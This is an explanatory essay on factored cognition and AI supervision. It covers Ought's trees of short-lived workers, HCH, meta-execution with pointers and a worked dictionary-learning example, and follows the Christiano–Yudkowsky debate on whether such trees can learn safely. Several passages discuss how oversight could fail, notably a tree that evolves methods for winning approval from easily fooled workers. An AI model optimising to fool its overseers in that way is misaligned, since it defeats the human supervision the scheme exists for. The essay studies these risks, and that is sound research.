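# Learning by explicit procedure in trees of short-lived workers

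## Short-lived workers, written notes and what learning changes

Factored cognition is a way of answering hard questions by splitting them into small ones and giving each to a separate worker. A worker can be a person or a copy of an AI model. Each worker sees a limited amount of text (its context), works for a few minutes or at most a day, hands over an answer, and keeps no memory of the job. Some AI safety researchers want to supervise powerful AI systems this way, because no single person could check everything such a system does, but many workers who each check a small part might together be able to.

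Many tasks are easy to divide among short-lived workers, but skills are harder. People need months of practice to read a language or use a branch of mathematics, and no worker lasts that long. The tree of workers as a whole would have to acquire the skill some other way. One proposal is that the workers carry out a learning procedure explicitly, each doing one step, and write down what the procedure produces. Researchers disagree about whether this could work and about what would count as success.

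### Fifteen minutes, or a day

The research organisation Ought ran experiments with people in the worker's role. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the worker is someone with a computer and fifteen minutes, which is enough time to look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations. A worker who has never heard of supersymmetry probably couldn't learn enough in that time to say what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. In a 2018 debate between Paul Christiano, who devised much of this line of research, and his fellow AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the workers live for a day.

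Why so short? Mostly to save money. Ought wants machine learning to take over the workers' job, and for that somebody has to record people deliberating, in explicit actions and narrow contexts, so that a model can imitate them. A million recorded episodes of fifteen minutes come to 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, which a large project could buy. A million episodes of a month each come to more than 80,000 years. (There is a floor as well. If the lifespan is too short, the worker spends all of it reading in and gets nothing done.)

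Short lives would severely limit workers who had to work alone, so Ought gives them assistants. During your fifteen minutes, you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes of subjective time but run so fast that you see their answers at once. This is one step of amplification, which means combining many calls to a weak agent into a stronger system. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the third level down holds a million workers. At fifteen minutes each, they have 250,000 hours in total, several times longer than anyone's career.

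Amplification is slow and expensive to run, so Christiano pairs it with distillation, in which developers train a single model to imitate the answers of the whole arrangement. That model then serves as the assistant in the next round. If H is the human and Aₙ is the model after n rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

Distillation changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that determine how it responds. No weights change within a single round of amplification.

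### Sequences and trees

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the simplest way of joining workers together, which is to line them up. Each worker gets the task, the number of calls still to come and the previous worker's partial answer, and tries to leave a better one. For a task x and three workers this is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where the innermost worker starts from a blank and the outermost finishes. This is already far more powerful than one worker, since the line can be as long as anyone likes. The restriction is that each worker has to be able to read the notes, and write new ones, within the time available. Ought built a small web app for experiments of this kind, called Relay. According to Ought's *Progress Update* (2018), participants took turns changing a shared workspace under a strict limit, for instance ten minutes a head.

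The other arrangement is a tree, in which a worker may pass sub-questions to further workers, who may do the same. Ought illustrates it with multiplication. A worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and asks two sub-questions:

- What is 300 × 5019? (Answer: 1,505,700.)
- What is 50 × 5019? (Answer: 250,950.)

That leaves one more 5019 to add, so the worker asks a third worker for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019, gets 1,761,669, and sends that up as its reply. The worker that multiplied 300 by 5019 was never given the number 351. If that multiplication had been too hard, it could have split the problem again.

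Real trees need a limit, so each question has a budget of calls, and a worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of that budget it may use. Without the limit, the tree becomes HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Christiano's idealised tree, in which a human answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as the same human would if they had the machine too. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful for arguing about what real trees can learn, because if the unlimited tree could never acquire a skill, no limited tree will.

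Sub-questions take time to answer in practice. If a worker's clock stops while they wait, they get extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the time limit. Ought prefers to have a new worker take over, so one person works up to the first sub-question, another continues from its answer, and so on. A single node of the tree is therefore handled by several people in turn. They share only the written workspace, so anything a worker doesn't write down is lost to the next.

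Language models fit the role easily, because a model's memory of a job is the text in front of it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* tested a version of the tree called "factored decomposition", in which a model writes sub-questions and then answers each one in a new context, without seeing the others. Sequences of models are common too. When a long job fills the context, a present-day model writes a summary and continues from that. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats such summaries as functionally the same thing as stored memories. It also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 gave too much weight to notes at the start of its context. Kimi always found a way to bring up a note about an apple, while Claude, another model, ignored the note.

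### What learning changes

Almost any learner, from a spreadsheet to a brain, has a stored state s, which shapes what it does, and an update rule U, which determines how the state changes after each experience e. A step of learning is then s′ = U(s, e).

A neural network's state is its weights, and the usual rule for updating them is gradient descent. The simplest case is a model with one weight w, which predicts a number y by multiplying an input x by w. If w is 3 and an example has x = 2 and y = 10, the model predicts 6, and the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which that error changes as w changes. Here it is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w slightly lowers the error. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a chosen step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.05, w rises from 3 to 3.8, the prediction rises to 7.6, and the squared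 error falls to 5.76. A large model has billions of weights and the calculus is more laborious, but each step has the same form. Training computes which way each weight should move to reduce the error, moves all of them slightly, and repeats this with the next examples.

A model's weights usually stop changing after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose developers train it, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. People then use the same frozen CodeBot for months. It can still do things that look like learning, which causes a lot of confusion about the word "learning".

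To return to the multiplication, someone who reads 7 × 8 off a printed table has looked up a fact. Someone who works out from three solved problems how to do a fourth has done more, but may lose the method once the page is taken away. Language models are good at learning from examples in this way, which is called in-context learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as adapting to examples "without parameter updates", meaning that the model's weights stay the same. Someone who has practised mental arithmetic all winter can glance at 351 × 5019, say "a bit over one and three quarter million", and notice straight away when another person's answer is a digit short. She can do this without a table or solved problems because the practice changed her.

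Workers in the tree never change. The ten-thousandth worker to meet a multiplication is as good at it as the first, unless it has something different to read. So if the tree learns anything, the change must be in its notes, meaning the rules, worked examples, tallies, tables of numbers and anything else it stores for later workers.

Caching is about the simplest kind of note. Ought suggests saving every worker's response together with the context that prompted it, and reusing the response whenever the same context recurs. One saved response can apply to many inputs, because a context can contain pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker may open a pointer or pass it on unopened. Suppose a worker has to find the length of list #1. Without opening the list, the worker asks whether it is empty. If it isn't, the worker asks for the list without its first item, asks for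 the length of that, and adds one. Because the worker never looked at the contents, these few saved actions amount to a general method for finding the length of any list.

Still, a cache only holds answers that some worker would have given anyway, so it saves labour without giving the tree any new ability. For a new skill, the notes would need to contain something that no worker could have written in one sitting, and that requires applying an update rule repeatedly. Ought has a form of question that would allow this. The workers get one pointer to everything observed so far and another to the system's current state, and they must decide what to do next and what the new state should be. (Meta-execution, a scheme of Christiano's in which workers carry out step by step the computation of what an agent should do, can handle an agent's state in the same way.) Deciding the new state means computing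 s′ = U(s, e), with people or models working out U in writing.

### Any program, in principle

A tree of forgetful workers can run a learning procedure, and the argument for this is older than electronic computers. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) examined what it means to calculate something by rule, and his "computer" was a person working on paper. He imagined that this person "never does more than one step at a sitting", then goes away and forgets all about it. Before leaving, the person writes a note with enough instructions to do the next step and write the next note. Turing calls the note the counterpart of the person's "state of mind". Because the note contains everything needed to continue, a stranger could take over the work.

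Turing's machine works along a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads a symbol, then follows a fixed table of rules that uses the symbol and the machine's current state to determine what it writes, where it moves and which state comes next. Turing also showed that one such machine can simulate any other. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes it as a machine of fixed structure that carries out different computations when different programs are put into its memory.

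Ought applies this directly by having each worker perform one step of a universal Turing machine. A worker then needs to see only the current square, and pointers to the neighbouring squares let the next worker move left or right. Any arrangement with pointers and either sequences or trees can therefore run any program, including gradient descent. In the one-weight example, a worker reads "w = 3" and the new data point and writes down the prediction. Another subtracts, another multiplies by the step size, and the last writes "w = 3.8" on a new line, leaving the old line in place. The tree's predictions are now better, although no individual worker has learned anything.

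The argument depends on some generous assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that Turing's infinite tape amounts to assuming an infinite memory. The workers must also make no mistakes, or catch the ones they make, and someone must pay for their time. If each worker spent fifteen minutes adjusting one weight, a single update to a model with a billion weights would take 250 million hours of work.

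But these objections are about practicality, and even people who think the tree cannot really learn tend to accept that it could in principle. In the discussion under his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that a language model can in a "trivial sense" do anything through its context window, because it can emulate a Turing machine without understanding what the machine is doing. But he doesn't think this leads to anything realistic or relevant to making AI safe.

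Even among people who grant universality, there is disagreement about whether anyone in the tree would understand what it had learned. This matters a great deal if the tree was meant to let people supervise an AI. They also disagree about whether the tree could correct itself, since a wrong answer may trace back to any of thousands of small steps, each of which looked fine to the worker who took it. It is also unclear whether notes can teach a skill, rather than facts about the skill, to a reader who has fifteen minutes, and how much work the whole process would take.

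Christiano holds that knowledge people can formalise can be spread across many short-lived workers, who could learn by carrying out explicit computations. Yudkowsky replies that the workers would end up running a program none of them understands, so their good sense and good intentions would not control what it does. Byrnes argues that notes are not enough, because a model's understanding has to be in its weights, and a reader whose weights never change comes to even excellent notes as a beginner every time. A fourth proposal is to leave the learning to ordinary training, which changes weights, and use the tree only to judge what the training produces.

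## The view that a tree can learn by computing openly

Christiano's most detailed proposal, meta-execution, has a wider purpose than learning. He starts with an agent, either a person or a model, that is competent and has acceptable values. He wants to combine many copies of it into a system that is more capable and harder to trick but keeps the same values. The copies carry out the process of deciding one small step at a time, and each copy works out only what should happen next rather than making the decision itself. If that process includes updating a stored state, the system as a whole learns, and every step of the learning is written down.

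Christiano describes meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a level of indirection.

### Messages that nobody alters

In the simplest kind of tree, the text of the question must contain everything a worker needs. This rules out even some routine tasks. Ought points out that such a tree can't sort a list of a million items, because the list is too long to fit in the first worker's question.

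Annotated functional programming deals with this by nesting messages inside one another. A message is text that can contain pointers to other messages, which can contain pointers of their own, so a few lines can stand for an object of any size. In Ought's version of the multiplication, one worker writes "What is [300] × [5019]?" and the next worker sees only "What is #1 × #2?" This worker can ask another whether #1 equals 1 without looking at #1. A book fits into the same format if each message holds a few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

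The scheme is "functional" in the programmer's sense, which means that operations produce new values without changing their inputs, just as adding 3 to 4 gives 7 without changing the 3 or the 4. A worker who asks for a sorted version of a list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the original. The two lists can share any parts that are the same, so keeping both needn't take twice the space.

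Christiano's reason for this rule has more to do with trust than tidiness. If several workers could overwrite one shared list, a worker changing an item would first need to know who else was relying on the list and what they expected to find there. These expectations differ from program to program, and Christiano would have to build them into the agent before it started. If nobody alters anything, a worker needs to understand only one duty, which Ought describes as returning what is most helpful "to the agent that instantiated you". People already have a rough idea of what an accurate and helpful answer is.

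### Asking the same assistant again

In weak HCH, an assistant answers one question and disappears. In strong HCH, the person who asked can keep a pointer to the assistant to ask it another question later, and can also put pointers to assistants inside messages. (Christiano usually means the strong form when he writes "HCH" without an adjective.) In Ought's example, a worker asks for the size of a football field, is told 4351 square metres, and then asks "What about a soccer field?", which only makes sense to somebody who saw the first question. A worker can also send a third assistant pointers to two others and ask it to let them debate something and report their arguments.

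The assistants don't change either. When A answers a question, the asker gets a pointer to a new agent, A′, which remembers the exchange. Ten workers could send A′ ten different follow-up questions, and none of the ten resulting agents would have a record of the other nine exchanges.

A computer can do this with a model, since software is easy to copy. It is harder with people, because you can't return someone to an earlier state of mind. Ought's solution is to have whoever is free read the workspace and take the follow-up question, as it already does when a worker is waiting for a sub-answer. Because the "memory" of A′ is just more notes, strong HCH remains compatible with workers who last fifteen minutes.

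Strong HCH creates a new difficulty once models replace the people. After a few rounds of amplification and distillation, the assistant may be more capable than the human who is supposed to direct it. The human could then stop dividing up the task and repeatedly send the same assistant back to work on it. That might produce good answers, but one long-running agent would be doing the work, leaving few small steps to check. The human could agree not to do this, but the system would then be somewhat less capable.

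### Carrying out a decision

Meta-execution starts by forming a message that asks what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. The colours are Christiano's labels for pointers. The state and the input can both be enormous. The first worker sees only the question and the two pointers, and has four operations available:

- look at the message behind a pointer;
- create a new worker and get a pointer to it;
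- send a worker a message, which may contain pointers, and see the reply;
- reply, which ends the job and sends the answer to whoever asked.

Each worker who receives a message has the same four operations, so the work spreads down the tree until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. The first worker's reply then determines what the system does.

That reply is itself a message, perhaps containing many pointers, and Christiano's system has to turn it into an action. It does this by asking very narrow questions. It asks what text the agent should output, then asks for the first character, then for the text without its first character, and so on. It identifies each character by asking for its numerical code. To identify a number, it can ask whether the number is zero and, if not, whether it is even or odd, and then continue with half of it, rounded down. The letter "c" has the code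 99, which takes fifteen such questions. If a worker gives an answer that isn't permitted, the system asks again. The process is laborious, but the software at the end never has to interpret loose prose.

After that the system asks what state the agent should end up in. This answer needs no decoding, because the state is also a message. The system stores it and uses it as [red] when the next input arrives. In the notation of a learning step, s′ = U(s, e), [red] is the old state s, [blue] is the experience e, and the workers together compute U. They can put anything into the new state, such as a diary, a table of weights, a grammar, or instructions for making better updates in future.

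Christiano limits the work with a budget like the one in Ought's trees, but counts looks as well as messages against it. The first worker might start with 10⁹ operations. Recipients return whatever they don't use. A worker with nothing left must reply at once, but it can use the reply to request more and explain how the budget was used.

### The level of indirection

The purpose of the indirection is the hardest part of the scheme to understand. In a question on the forum LessWrong, Donovan tried to work out what the scheme would look like without the indirection. His best guess was that the tree would start from the specific question somebody wanted answered, rather than the general question of what an agent should do next.

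Ought shows the difference with the task "Read this book and tell me why x did y." In an ordinary tree, a worker reads that sentence and decides what to do. In meta-execution, the worker is asked "What action should we take in context #1?" and can find out about the context only by opening it bit by bit:

- #1 is a question whose first word is #2 and whose other words are #3.
- #2 is a word whose first letter is #4 and whose other letters are #5.
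- #4 is the letter "R".

To find out what the task is, a worker may have to ask other workers what the first word is, and one of them may have to ask about its letters. A whole tree of workers then makes a decision that one person would make in the ordinary tree.

One reason to read a sentence in this roundabout way is security. Some text might mislead or upset a worker who read all of it, but it is less likely to affect a worker who sees only a letter or a word. Donovan suggested, more as a question than a claim, that HCH and annotated functional programming supply most of the capability and that the indirection supplies most of the security.

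The indirection is also useful for learning. A worker with time for only one chapter of a mathematics textbook won't learn the concepts needed for the hard problems at the end of the book. For the tree to solve those problems, its workers have to manipulate objects that none of them can reason about directly. Meta-execution makes this possible by letting a worker pass along a pointer to an object, ask a question about the object and act on the answer, without ever seeing all of it.

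### A dictionary entry from ten sentence pairs

A small case shows how all this fits together. Suppose that a tree is learning to translate German, and that it has no settled translation for the word "Schloss". Somebody has suggested two, "castle" and "lock". The input, #2, is a list of ten German sentences containing the word, each with an English translation. The state before the lesson is:

- #1: a dictionary in which the entry for "Schloss" (castle or lock?) is #3 and the other entries are #4.
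- #3: "Schloss: castle 0, lock 0, neither 0. No translation chosen."

The question is what state an agent in state #1 should be in after reading the sentence pairs in #2. The first worker opens #1, finds the entry, and asks a second worker to update #3 from the pairs in #2.

The second worker opens #2 and sees a pointer to the first pair and a pointer to the rest of the list. It sends the first pair to a third worker and asks which of the two translations appears there. The third worker opens the pair, reads "Das Schloss steht auf dem Hügel" and "The castle stands on the hill", and replies "castle". It doesn't need to know any German. The second worker then asks a fourth to add one to the count for "castle". The fourth opens the entry, which still has three zeros, and replies with a new entry with the first zero changed to a one. The second worker passes the new entry and the rest of the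 list to a fifth worker, who does what the second did, with nine pairs left.

This continues until a worker opens the list and finds it empty. That worker opens the entry, sees that "castle" is ahead, writes this down as the translation to use, and replies. The answer travels back up to the first worker, who puts it into a new dictionary:

- #35: a dictionary in which the entry for "Schloss" is #34 and the other entries are #4.
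- #34: "Schloss: castle 7, lock 2, neither 1. Use 'castle'."

In the pair counted under "neither", the translator had written "palace". The old dictionary, with its zeros, is still stored under #1. The other entries didn't change, so both versions point to the same #4. When the next batch of sentences arrives, the system starts from #35.

The work comes to this, leaving out the separate question of what text to output, since this agent has nothing to announce:

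| Job | Workers | Looks | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the entry and build the new dictionary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the next pair from the list | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Find the list empty and choose a translation | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Read a pair and report the translation used | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Add one to a count | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 33 | 31 |

That is 64 operations. If the first worker had started with a budget of 50, the tree would have stopped after eight pairs, and the worker holding the last two would have had to return the entry as it stood and ask for more. Thirty-two workers with fifteen minutes each would have eight hours between them, though most would need only a few seconds. A larger dictionary would add few operations. If the entries are in alphabetical order and each look halves the range, sixteen looks are enough to find a word among 50,000.

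The dictionary has improved even though no worker's German has, so tomorrow's translations will be better than today's. Anybody can open #34, read the reason for recommending "castle", and check the ten sentences.

The tree could also do more than count. Suppose that both "lock" sentences mention a door, "Tür". A second set of workers could tally which other words occur alongside each translation, and the entry could then recommend "lock" near "Tür" and "castle" elsewhere. With more sentences, the workers could test that rule, drop it if it failed and try others. The strongest argument for applying Christiano's view to language is that much of what a translator knows about a word could be put in this form, by a procedure that is open at every step.

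Still, the example is easy because a person supplied the two candidates, chose sentences that contained the word, and decided that counting was the right way to learn from them. The tree only had to carry out that update rule. It is harder to work out which entry, count or rule to change after a bad translation, or to do the computation for a learner with millions of adjustable numbers instead of three.

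### Reusing and inspecting old work

Ought proposes several extensions that would make such a learner more practical. One is to save and reuse workers' actions, as in the method for finding the length of a list. In the German lesson, ten workers took a pair from the list, and none of them needed to open a sentence or an entry. If their colleagues' replies also come back behind pointers, all ten workers see and do the same thing, so the system could save the first one's actions and do without the other nine. If the word and its candidate translations are behind pointers as well, the saved actions contain only a method of study, with the German left in the dictionary, and would work for any word there.

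Once a worker opens a particular sentence, the worker's saved response applies only to that sentence and can't be reused for another. Ought suggests that machine learning could help by predicting when to keep a value behind its pointer, or by recognising that two differently worded questions mean the same thing.

Another extension is to keep workspaces open after they have produced an answer. In the basic scheme, a worker's reply is final, and a poor reply affects everything that relies on it. If workspaces stay open, a tree can start from an answer such as "I don't know" and improve it indefinitely. Each new worker gets one workspace and either makes a small improvement or passes. When an answer changes, the system marks as stale any workspace that used it, and other workers revisit those workspaces.

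Suppose somebody later finds a misprint in the fourth sentence pair, and the translation should have been "lock". A worker rereads that pair. The fourth addition and the six after it must be redone, because each started from the previous count. The other nine readings can be kept. This is useful because a learner can undo a lesson without starting over.

If workspaces persist, something has to choose which one to improve next. No worker can, since each sees only one. Ought suspects that cycling through all of them might be good enough in theory, but expects the choice to have a big effect on efficiency in practice. How budgets should work is also unclear. Ought's best guess is that each new workspace should start with a small budget, and that increasing the budget should mark the workspace as stale so that a worker returns to use the extra.

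A learner also has to cope with new information arriving over time. One of Ought's methods is to put the complete record of observations behind a pointer and rerun the whole computation whenever the record grows. A tree that kept no state would then relearn everything each time. If the ten sentence pairs were the first of ten such batches, it would read 10 pairs, then 20, then 30, and 550 by the end. A tree that passed its dictionary from one batch to the next would read 100. (Persistent workspaces would recover much of the difference, because the readings of the old pairs wouldn't be stale.)

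Practising with a living speaker is harder, because someone who has already heard a question won't react as if hearing it for the first time. Ought suggests handling this with a pointer that no worker can copy and that works only once. The speaker's reply comes with a new pointer for the next remark.

Finally, a worker can use reflection, which means asking for a pointer to the whole tree of workspaces as data and having other workers examine it. They could find out how the tree spent its budget, or whether any part of it carried out a very large search. In the German case, they could look for entries whose "neither" count keeps rising, which would suggest that the list of candidates is missing a translation. Ought sees this as a possible remedy for failures that nobody notices because every worker's own step looks reasonable.

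Reflection may not be much of a remedy, for a reason Ought itself gives. The workers who examine a large computation also see only small parts of it, so they may fail for the same reason the original workers did. A tree may therefore be unable to use reflection to repair itself unless it can already reason well about large computations.

### How much pointers add

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out some of what a tree with pointers can do that a tree without them can't. His *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) improves one of the results. Both sort problems in the standard way, by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets longer. Hubinger assumes that training produces an optimal model and that the human can reliably solve any problem in the class P, where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's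 length. He asks which problems the model would always get right if the human followed the best strategy he could find.

Without pointers, the tree can solve at least every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The human has the tree simulate a Turing machine without writing out its tape, which could be too long for anyone to read. To find the machine's state at step 1,000,000, the human asks three questions about step 999,999: what the state and current symbol were, which symbol was to the left, and which was to the right. The copies who answer these ask similar questions about step 999,998, and so on back to the start. This works because a short numeral can name an enormous step, so each copy handles only a few short questions, though the whole tree may ask an enormous number.

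This method stops working when even the step number is too long to write. Strong HCH removes that limit by allowing pointers. The human keeps the tape behind pointers, as in Ought's version of the Turing machine, so a step takes the same time however long the tape is. The tree can therefore solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually.

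These results are about optimal models, and readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued about whether they apply to anything else. One commenter pointed out that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, no real system will reach the optimum, so a safety argument that assumes the optimum won't cover the systems people build. Another objected to treating a human as equivalent to P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, but people also have limited time. They can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P, and they can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

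Pointers help with learning in a fairly narrow way, by removing a limit on how much one worker can hand to another. A tree can therefore keep a dictionary, a grammar or a theory that is too big for any one worker to read. The proofs don't indicate how many workers it would take to build one, or whether people would know what instructions to give the workers.

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), about a tree of realistic people. The tree has ten levels, and each person has a day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. That is about 1.1 billion people, with three million years of thinking time between them. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter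 replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do with their day.

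## The objection that workers would run a program they do not understand

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) poses a harder problem than becoming fluent in calculus in a day. He imagines clever workers who live for one day, begin knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He asks how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks, without just operating a Turing machine that runs a general AI. Christiano's replies appear in the same post, between Yudkowsky's paragraphs.

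### A method with no everyday picture

Gradient descent, which raised the weight w from 3 to 3.8 in the one-weight example, uses only the slope of the error. The slope doesn't show how far w can move before the error stops falling, so somebody has to choose a cautious step size. Newton's method also uses the second derivative, or curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. It divides the size of the slope by the curvature to get the size of the step. In the example the slope was −16 and the curvature is 2 × 2² = 8, so the step is 16 / 8 = 2. This takes w from 3 to 5, and the model then predicts 10, the correct answer.

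With more weights, the error can form a long narrow valley, steep across and nearly flat along the bottom. Martens (2010) argued in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* that such valleys were a large part of why deep networks were so hard to train. Suppose the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it. With a step size above 0.02, gradient descent bounces from wall to wall in growing jumps. With a step size of 0.01, it reaches the valley floor immediately, but each step then covers only 1% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so it takes about 230 steps to get nine-tenths of the way. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction and reaches the minimum in one step.

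Unfortunately, moving one weight can change the slope for every other weight. The second derivatives therefore form a square table, called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each weight. For a million weights that is 10¹² entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table. All it needs is the result of multiplying the table by a direction d, which is a list of proposed changes to the weights, and it can get that from two gradients:

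Hd ≈ (∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)) / ε

Here H is the table, θ is the list of weights, f is the error, ∇f is its gradient and ε is a small number. For example, if the error is a² + ab + 2b², its gradient is (2a + b, a + 4b), which is (3, 5) at a = 1 and b = 1. A hundredth of a step in the direction (1, 2) leads to a = 1.01 and b = 1.02, where the gradient is (3.04, 5.09). Subtracting the old gradient and dividing by 0.01 gives (4, 9), the same as multiplying (1, 2) by the full table. With a million weights, this still takes only one extra gradient.

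A procedure called conjugate gradient then uses these products to find a good step. It searches one direction at a time, choosing each so that progress along it doesn't undo earlier progress. In the worst case this takes as many rounds as there are weights, but much of the benefit comes early, so Martens stops well before the end. Training his networks rarely took more than 200 full steps, compared with tens of thousands for the usual form of gradient descent.

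Yudkowsky admits that his example, Hessian-free optimisation, was slightly out of date, since nobody used the method any more. He chose it because it has no simple metaphor. You can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but no such comparison would let the beginner use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. Even if a good metaphor existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

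### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling pieces of paper. The rules produce sensible replies in Chinese, though the person understands none of them. Searle used this to argue that running a program isn't the same as understanding. Yudkowsky accepts that the room as a whole understands Chinese, but he points out that the person inside has no influence over what the replies say, so a reply that orders dinner won't reflect that person's taste in food.

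Christiano once described his tree to Yudkowsky as people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while none of them has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and said that Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not unfair.

The tree therefore either never gets as far as Hessian-free optimisation or gets there by steps that none of the workers understand. In the second case, the tree has the skill, but Yudkowsky thinks the workers' good intentions don't control how the tree uses it, because good intentions only apply to things a person understands. He compares the workers to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Giving them permission to break the rules wouldn't help much, because a kind person who is allowed to write a different symbol still can't tell which symbol would do any good.

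Christiano replies that a system goes wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, meaning that something in it is searching hard for ways to achieve the wrong thing. His argument for safety was never that a system must have good aims if its parts do. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such a search, and repeat the process. If that worked, it would matter less that the workers couldn't follow the whole computation.

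But a harmful search could quite easily enter the tree. Suppose the tree developed its methods by trying a great many and keeping the ones that workers approved of. Yudkowsky expects this would produce something very good at getting approval from people who live for one day, and such people are not hard to fool. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out harmful optimisation, and that if they did, his original problem would remain. He thought the real disagreement was about how finely people can divide thinking.

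### Would short-lived people reach good answers?

Christiano's usual model for amplification is the Go program AlphaGo. Its neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from those moves to find better ones, and training teaches the network to suggest the better moves directly. Yudkowsky thinks this works because the rules of Go determine who won. He contrasts AlphaGo with a network that plays slightly better if it thinks for longer, but only up to a point. You could train a second network to start where the first one ends up after 100 rounds of thought, and run it for 200 more. If the first network would never have become a strong player however long it thought, this won't produce one, because nothing outside the network indicates whether its play is getting better or worse.

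Christiano accepts the comparison and says that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that humans, even ones with only a short time, "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face".

Yudkowsky would have some confidence in a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But Christiano's workers live for only a day, and Yudkowsky understood that the first of them would be less intelligent than an average person. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one-day lives would ever invent fire or the wheel.

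Neither of them offers much evidence on this point, but the claim that workers will converge is more plausible for Hessian-free optimisation than for ethics, because workers can try a training method on a small network and see whether the error falls. Martens relied on the same kind of feedback. Optimisation researchers had studied the basic method for decades, but he found that existing versions didn't work for neural networks or were far too slow. He had to change how the method limited its steps, how it used data and when it stopped. A tree could also find a working method by experiment, but keeping whatever scores well is also a good way to create the harmful search that Christiano wants to avoid.

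### Understanding one layer each

The dilemma seems to leave out a possibility, which is that every worker understands one part properly and nobody understands the whole. People build most large software this way. The person who writes one part needs to know what the neighbouring parts promise to deliver, but doesn't need to know how they work inside. Hessian-free optimisation divides up quite neatly:

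| Part | What it is given | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The weights and some data | The slope of the error for each weight |
| Product | A direction | The Hessian times that direction |
| Conjugate gradient | The current slope, and a way to get products | A good step |
| Outer loop | A proposed step | New weights, and a decision about how cautious to be next time |

The conjugate gradient part solves simultaneous linear equations, so a worker who had spent the day learning algebra might be able to follow it without knowing that the numbers were slopes. The product part needs some calculus, but the worker doing it doesn't need to know what the products are for.

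When there is a lot of data, using all of it for every product is too slow. A conscientious worker on the product part might decide to use a fresh sample each time, so that no single sample has too much influence. Each product would be a reasonable estimate, but the method would break, because conjugate gradient only works if the table stays the same throughout a run. Martens therefore keeps the sample fixed until the run ends. A worker could easily follow this rule once it was in the notes, but discovering it requires knowing a bit about both parts. So the middle case is real, and it weakens Yudkowsky's dilemma for a method that somebody has already divided up well. It does less to explain how workers would find the right division themselves, and Yudkowsky had asked about invention.

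In the comments under the post, Christiano makes the stronger claim that short-lived workers can divide up anything that people can formalise, including calculus. He thinks intuition is mostly a faster way to reach conclusions that the formal machinery would also reach. Workers could even divide up a theory that nobody holds in full. For example, if the theory is that reality is the only thing satisfying both A and B, one worker can be responsible for A and another for B.

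Another commenter doubted that this would work for the most interesting scientific problems. Scientists searching for a solution often have to keep track of where they are, where they have been and what they have concluded, and there may be no short summary of all that. A scientist could spend her whole week catching up on what her predecessors had done and then disappear, leaving the next scientist to do the same. Workers on one branch of a search may also need to use what was learned in another, but workers in a tree only pass messages up and down. Christiano answered that many workers could hold the state between them, and that a worker who needs the results of another branch can run that branch again. This would be very wasteful, but he only needs the full tree to work in principle, because a distilled model would do most of the work in practice.

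The workers' lifespan also matters. One commenter worried that workers would become "human transistors", like ants in a colony whose behaviour none of them understands. He thought it plausible that large teams of scientists who each had a week could safely match any human intellectual progress. They could spend a day or two absorbing a digest of earlier work and still have time to add to it. But he didn't think that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 1.7 million hours in total, could match one scientist's week without turning into transistors. On this view, the tree is safe only while individual workers can still understand the relevant knowledge. Yudkowsky's one-day workers fall between these two cases, and Ought's fifteen-minute workers are close to the ten-minute case that worried the commenter.

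A commenter, Eli, compared the tree to a company. Companies do things no employee could do alone. They also misbehave, but usually only moderately, because the executives have a fairly good idea of the whole. I think this comparison is weaker than it first seems.

Executives develop their understanding over years, whereas the worker at the top of the tree has a day at most. Executives can also assume that a small team can't do much damage, but an assistant in the tree may have millions of others working for it.

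### Knowing what the program knows

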